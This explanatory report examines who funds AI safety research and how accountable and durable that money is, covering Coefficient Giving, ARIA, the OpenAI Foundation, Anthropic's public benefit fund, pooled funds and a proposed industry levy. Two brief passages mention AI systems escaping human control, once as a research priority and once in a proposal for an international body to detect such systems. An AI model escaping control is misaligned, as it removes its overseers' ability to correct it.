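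Coefficient's priorities also seem to have changed. In 2025 it set a high bar for new approaches to aligning very capable AI. A year later it gave $160 million to Resolution, which wants to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. That grant was four times what Coefficient had expected to spend on all 21 areas in the earlier call. Public and private funders ended up supporting similar ideas partly because both backed Geoffrey Irving, who had left the AI Security Institute to run Resolution.

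ARIA is a better example of a government choosing differently from private funders. Delaney and colleagues report that it put £59 million into research on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, more than twice what the Alignment Project raised. Labs had little reason to fund this work because it seemed unlikely to improve their current products. However, ARIA paid for it as a national programme and did not need a pooled fund.

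### Do a few funders narrow the field?

Coefficient is much larger than the other foundations in the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, at least seven times as much as Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund combined. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in a year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI would total about $298 million over several years if it paid them in full.

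One dominant funder is a problem mainly for unusual ideas. If each funder has a 20 per cent chance of accepting an odd but promising proposal, the chance that at least one of five accepts it is 67 per cent when they judge independently. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance falls back to 20 per cent.

AI safety funders partly overlap in the programmes they support and the advisers they use. Schmidt Sciences supports the Alignment Project, the programme on interacting agents and the AI Safety Fund, and ARIA supports the first two. Yoshua Bengio advises both the Alignment Project and the Astralis call. Some overlap is inevitable because the field has few experienced people, but counting funders therefore overstates how many independent judgements a proposal gets.

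However, foundations also fund research outside the labs' favourite topics, including control, alignment theory, governance and interactions between agents. The Frontier Model Forum reported that even the AI Safety Fund, which depends partly on company money, gave some of its 11 grants in one round to biosecurity. Silva and Oduro found only one conference paper mainly about biological risk. Private funders may therefore widen the range of research beyond what labs would do alone, but still leave it narrower than it would be with more independent funders.

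### Safety and ethics

Foundations look less broad in AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

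Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95 per cent of 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics neither seriously discussed the other field's ideas nor combined them with their own. The figure makes the divide look worse than it is, because a paper on the inner workings of a model has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and most of those came from ethics. The two fields overlapped most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

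Critics of safety research argue that spending money and attention on a possible catastrophe takes them away from people AI is already harming. Paper counts offer only limited support for this. In Silva and Oduro's sample, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, so ethics did not shrink as safety grew. But at the main technical conferences safety moved ahead, with 6.4 per cent of papers in 2025 against 4.2 per cent for ethics. Paper counts also don't measure the size of each project's budget.

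The divide between safety and ethics can hurt safety research itself. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro had told their language model to class most studies of social bias as ethics, so their definitions partly explain the low number. Stronger evidence comes from several papers that showed toxicity filters or alignment training harming speakers of African American English, all of which presented this as an ethics problem. A filter that blocks harmless sentences because of a user's dialect is faulty, and the safety team that built it needs to know.

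Private funders support work on both sides. The Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded Strauss and colleagues' criticism of the labs' priorities. In 2026 Coefficient offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). But that is only 1 to 3 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety that year, and a separate programme does little to bring the two fields together.

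### Three reasons why a question goes unanswered

A research question may go unanswered because no funder wants to pay for the work, because outsiders lack the access they need, or because too few people know how to do it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a government that misjudges the cause could spend a lot of money without getting the question answered.

| Gap | Likely main cause | Most useful remedy |
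|---|---|---|
| Interactions between agents | Few funders wanted the work until recently | Money from any source |
| Safety methods that fail particular groups | Safety funders treat it as another field's job | A funder that covers both fields |
| How released AI affects its users | Companies hold the data | Access for outside researchers |
| New theories of how to align very capable AI | Few people can do or judge the work | Training and long careers |

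Public money can directly fill a research gap only when the cause is a lack of funders. For example, a pooled fund could call for proposals on how safety filters handle dialect and fund the best ones. This research would need no new laws or secret data, because researchers can test many filters through the same interface as ordinary users.

Money helps much less when researchers lack access to the systems or data they need to study. Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities struggle to examine or reproduce the systems that private labs keep to themselves. A psychologist with a £1 million grant still can't find out whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent if the company won't share its records. Companies have the records but risk lawsuits if they publish findings from them. These obstacles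 may best explain why universities and companies both do so little research on AI's effects after release.

Strauss and colleagues suggest treating these records somewhat like data from financial markets. Companies would remove private details and give approved academics limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection for taking part. Governments would have to write the rules, but private grants could fund the research.

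A shortage of people is harder to identify. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, so many researchers want to do this work. It turned down 41 shortlisted projects, which would have cost about £18 million at its average grant size. If those projects were good, the fund was short of money. If reviewers rejected them because the plans were weak, it was short of people who could write better ones.

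Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries. These can attract people from outside the field, but in the short run they mostly move the same experts between employers. Doctoral places and fellowships add people to the field, though a student who starts in 2027 may not finish until after 2030.

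## Who answers for the private money, and whether it will last

A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 needs a funder that will still be paying in 2030. The public, which has to live with the results of AI safety research, needs a way to object if the funder chooses badly. Private funders vary widely in how well they meet these two needs, and public funders don't always meet them either.

### Who can overrule each funder

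An ordinary American foundation answers to very few people. The donor picks the first board, which picks its own successors. In return for its tax exemption, the foundation must publish a yearly return that lists its directors, investments and grants. It must also pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year and avoid deals with insiders. The tax authorities can penalise it for breaking these rules, and a state attorney general can sue directors who misuse the money, but neither can intervene just because a grant was unwise.

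Many foundations pay out little more than the minimum. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) put the median payout in 2024 at 5.1 per cent among the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher payouts.

Coefficient Giving has mostly recommended grants for other funders to make, chiefly Good Ventures, the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so these rules cover much of the money it directs. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, but did not name the nonprofit. It presumably files a return like any other, but outsiders can't find that return without knowing the nonprofit's name.

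The OpenAI Foundation has far more power than an ordinary foundation and fewer rules about spending. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). It also appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety (Fortune, 2026). The foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, a category with no minimum payout. Its 2025 grants of $41 million came to about 0.025 per cent of its assets, whereas a 5 per cent minimum would have required more than $8 billion. It could hardly have raised that much quickly, because nearly all its assets were a stake in a private company.

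The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the foundation. Before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they obtained promises about safety and advance notice of major governance changes. The foundation's directors could overrule the company, but nearly all of them also sat on the company's board at the time.

OpenAI's nonprofit board has tried to overrule the company's management once, when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A paper described in Fortune argues that such overseers hurt investors and also set back the safety they were meant to protect. It also expresses doubt that the 2025 restructuring constrains anyone more than the old arrangement did.

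#### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic chose a different legal form for the fund it announced in October 2026, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Anthropic says this lets it switch between kinds of giving more easily than a charity could. Such a company does not have to pay out a minimum amount or publish a list of its grants. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. A week after the announcement, it had not decided who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

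The plan requires stockholders to approve the fund, but it is unclear whether they have. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contributed 846.84 million shares by the time of its stock-market listing, which would imply that they had. But two days after that report, Pollard still said the company "plans" to make the contribution. Neither report records a vote. If the vote comes after the listing, the founders can probably approve the fund on their own, because a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

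Anthropic owns the fund, so control of the fund depends on who controls Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to choose the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees appoint their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the agreement that governs the trust was not public in October.

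When Anthropic set up the trust, it gave a large majority of stockholders some power to check the trustees, and the required majority rises over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-offering document that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust.

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to the public, but the public can't enforce it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In listed companies, Delaware law lets stockholders sue over the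 balancing duty only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A worker who loses a job to AI and gets nothing from the fund couldn't sue the directors over this duty.

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Delaware requires the company to report to stockholders on that benefit at least every two years, but lets it set its own standards.

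#### Public institutes and pooled funds

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Ministers set its budget, MPs can question them about it, and the National Audit Office checks the department's accounts. Journalists can request documents, although the government can withhold anything that bears on national security. These checks are slow, and few voters will choose a party because of its alignment grants. But a newly elected government can replace the institute's leaders or change its purpose, while no one outside Coefficient has that power over it.

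A pooled fund has whatever checks its founders write into its rules. At CEPI, the vaccine fund, contributors hold four of the board's 12 voting seats and independent experts hold the other eight. The contributors as a group must also approve any single investment above $100 million. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives half its 20 voting seats to countries and groups that receive its money or represent those who do. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each half, so poor countries and their allies can block decisions that rich donors favour.

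| Funder | Who appoints its leaders | What it must publish | Who can stop a bad decision | Say for people in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US foundation | The donor at first, then the board | Yearly return with directors, investments and grants | The board; courts and tax authorities if it breaks the law | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Yearly return | The board; two attorneys general, within limits | None |
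| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, as its owner | No charity return | Anthropic's board; stockholders with enough shares, in court | Only as stockholders |
| British AI Security Institute | Ministers and officials | Departmental accounts and most documents on request | Ministers, Parliament and eventually voters | None |
| Pooled fund | Depends on its rules, usually with a role for contributors | Whatever its rules require | Its board, or contributors that withhold money | Contributors, and others if the rules give them seats |

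### Reich's case against foundations, and for them

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who advised the American AI safety institute in 2024, thinks big foundations need a special justification in a democracy. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that a foundation turns private wealth into public power and can keep that power long after the donor's death. Companies that serve people badly lose customers and politicians who do so lose votes, but a foundation has no customers or voters to lose. Its grantees are best placed to notice its mistakes, but they have a reason not to criticize it because they hope for another grant.

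Taxpayers also help pay for private giving. Collins and colleagues estimate that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar a very rich person gives to charity, because of the taxes the donor avoids. Many gifts cost the public much less, but even at half that rate, the public would pay for more than a third of the gift without any say in where it goes.

Reich still sees a role for foundations, because they can pay for experiments that may take decades, whereas companies need a return within a few years and politicians want results before the next election. Foundations can also back ideas that most voters would reject today. The public can later decide whether to take over an experiment that works, and a government hasn't committed its budget to one that fails.

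Coefficient's early grants for alignment fit this defence well. So does Resolution's grant, since nobody knows whether its approach will work. The defence is weaker for a service that has already proved useful, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities. By Reich's reasoning, governments should then decide whether to adopt the service, and a foundation that keeps funding it indefinitely is no longer running an experiment.

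A government can take over privately funded work, as Britain's did when its institute took up a kind of testing that private money had helped to develop. If private spending does displace public spending, it would probably do so at the point of handover, when a minister can put off adopting a successful experiment because somebody else is still paying for it.

The argument from patience also depends on a funder's legal form. A foundation with an endowment can promise to support work on a question for thirty years. Anthropic's fund could probably do the same, but its owner is a company with competitors and large bills, and it can change the fund's purpose more freely than a charity's directors could.

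### Whose voters count

Most of the large donors to AI safety research are American, but an AI failure could harm people anywhere. A Kenyan or an Indonesian has no vote on whether the money should go to preventing a future model from escaping or to stopping fraud with today's models. Their governments can also do little about the choice, because the foundations and nearly all the leading labs are outside their jurisdiction.

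A donor's values can strongly affect such choices. Olson reports that in October 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich was attacking Anthropic and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how donations can do the most good. Health ministries make comparable judgements when they decide which treatments to pay for, but voters can remove the minister and patients can often challenge the decision.

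But governments answer mainly to their own voters. A Kenyan has no more say over Britain's AI Security Institute than over Coefficient Giving. American donors may do more for people abroad than their government does. In July 2026, a year after the United States closed its aid agency, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell directs money mostly to health programmes in poor countries.

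Moving AI safety research from an American foundation to an American agency would therefore give Americans more say, while everyone else would have about as little as before. A government can at least bind itself by treaty and share control with other governments, and it has diplomats whose job is to hear other countries' complaints. A pooled fund could go further and reserve board seats for countries that pay nothing, as the Global Fund does, though its richest contributors might then give less because they would have less control.

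An international body doesn't need government money to start. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international organisation, independent of AI developers and of any single country, to watch for AI systems that have escaped human control. They call steady funding from outside the industry the most useful structural step, but they think philanthropists could pay to build the organisation now. A fund's charter can therefore do more for its international legitimacy than the source of its initial funding, provided the donors actually give up control.

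### What happens when AI shares fall

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. By his comparison, reported by Stan, that is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion. Both estimates rest on the valuations of the same few companies, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also cover giving to every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. If 1 per cent of Berger's figure went to AI safety research, the field would receive $400 million a year.

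Berger's figure is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic did its half in November 2026, when it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps most of that money and plans to spend much of it on computing. Charities stand to gain from the shares that its founders, employees and new public benefit fund hold. The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard. The pledge, the fund and a scheme that matches employees' gifts would together amount to about 20 per cent of the company's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

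Little of this money can reach charities soon, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe". The founders set no public timetable for their giving when they made the pledge, so charities can't plan around it.

The value of the pledges changes daily with Anthropic's share price. The shares closed at about $97 on their first day and $88.91 on the second, fell below $83 within a week, and were about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December, according to the Associated Press, Zinner and Fortune. The 846.84 million shares meant for the public benefit fund were worth less than $70 billion in late November and about $102 billion in early December. The difference is roughly thirty times what Coefficient expects to commit to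 AI safety in all of 2026.

Anthropic's board may also add up to 2 per cent of the company's shares to the fund each time the price rises by half from the offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50. The fund would then hold even more of a single stock just after its price had risen.

Anthropic's recovery was unusual, since most other AI shares fell that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

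Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with $8 billion in AI shares and $2 billion in other assets. If AI shares fall by 80 per cent and nothing else changes, it has $3.6 billion left, a loss of 64 per cent. If it spends 5 per cent of its assets each year, its annual spending falls from $500 million to $180 million. It could keep spending $500 million a year, but it would run out of money in about seven years unless its investments recovered. A foundation with only a fifth of its money in AI shares would have lost 16 per cent.

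Falls of that size do happen. The Nasdaq lost 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation held mostly shares in Hewlett-Packard and its offshoot Agilent. Its assets shrank from about $13 billion to less than half that, and it cut grants and staff. A concentrated holding can also rise sharply. The Lilly Endowment's assets have more than doubled since 2022 because of the new weight-loss drugs, according to Collins and colleagues, though it paid out only 3 per cent of them in 2024.

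A foundation that spends little of its wealth is better protected against a fall in its value. An 80 per cent fall would cut the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion to $33 billion, enough to spend $1 billion a year for 33 years. But it would have to find buyers for its shares during a slump, and its board might be less willing to give.

The harm from a crash would also depend on its cause. If AI shares fell because the technology had stopped improving, the world would need less safety research, and losing the money would do limited harm. But if they fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, foundations would become poorer just when the research was most urgent. Labs would lose revenue too, so their safety teams might shrink. Stan makes the related point that evaluators increasingly depend on the share prices of the industry they examine.

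### When governments cut instead

Public funding can also fall suddenly. In November 2020 the British government decided to cut foreign aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income, blaming the cost of the pandemic. The following March, UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder that now helps to pay for the Alignment Project, told researchers it would have £125 million for aid-funded projects in the coming year. That was about 51 per cent of what it had already promised them, a shortfall of £120 million, and universities had to shrink or stop projects that were already under way.

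Like the Packard Foundation's grantees, the researchers had done nothing wrong. They did have people to complain to, and MPs from the governing party joined the opposition in trying to reverse the cut. Public accountability gave the critics a hearing but didn't save the grants, because the government won the vote in July 2021 by 333 to 298.

A research group funded by both a foundation and a government is less likely to lose all its money than a group with only one of them, as long as both don't cut funding at the same time. They usually cut funding for different reasons, but a large fall in AI shares might affect both. It would leave donors who hold those shares with less to give, and it would reduce tax receipts in countries whose growth depends on AI, especially the United States. Money from several governments, or a reserve that a fund builds up in good years, would protect researchers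 better than a second donor who also holds AI shares.

### Making developers pay by law

A compulsory levy would take money from AI companies but let public officials decide how to spend it. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, a levy of 0.5 per cent would raise about $336 million a year from Anthropic alone, almost as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Revenue can also fall in a slump, but it usually moves less than share prices.

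The United States has charged drug companies in a similar way since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell a new drug, and in the 2025 budget year the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The agency used the money to hire reviewers. The US General Accounting Office found in a 2002 report that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

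Faster reviews may have let more unsafe drugs through. According to the same report, the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. A change that small could easily be due to chance. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues presented stronger evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

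Drug companies were paying for quicker decisions, and the law reflected what they wanted. The deadlines came with the fees, and for the first ten years the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

An AI levy could avoid some of this. A testing institute that charged a fee for each model would earn more when labs released more, but a levy on revenue or computing power would not depend on any single release. Congress could set the rate in advance and keep companies out of the talks about what the institute studies. But drug companies accept the fees partly because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. AI labs need no such approval in the United States, so they would get less in return for a levy and would probably fight it harder.

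The drug-fee law also guards against displacement by letting the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a floor that rises with inflation. Without that condition, Congress could have cut the agency's budget by a dollar for every dollar the companies paid. A government that set up an AI levy could copy the rule. A pooled fund could refuse to count levy money as a member's contribution unless that member maintained its existing spending.

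International levies are harder because most of the companies are in the United States. Other governments could tax what AI companies sell to their residents, but the US government may object. Canada planned to tax the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, but dropped the plan in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.
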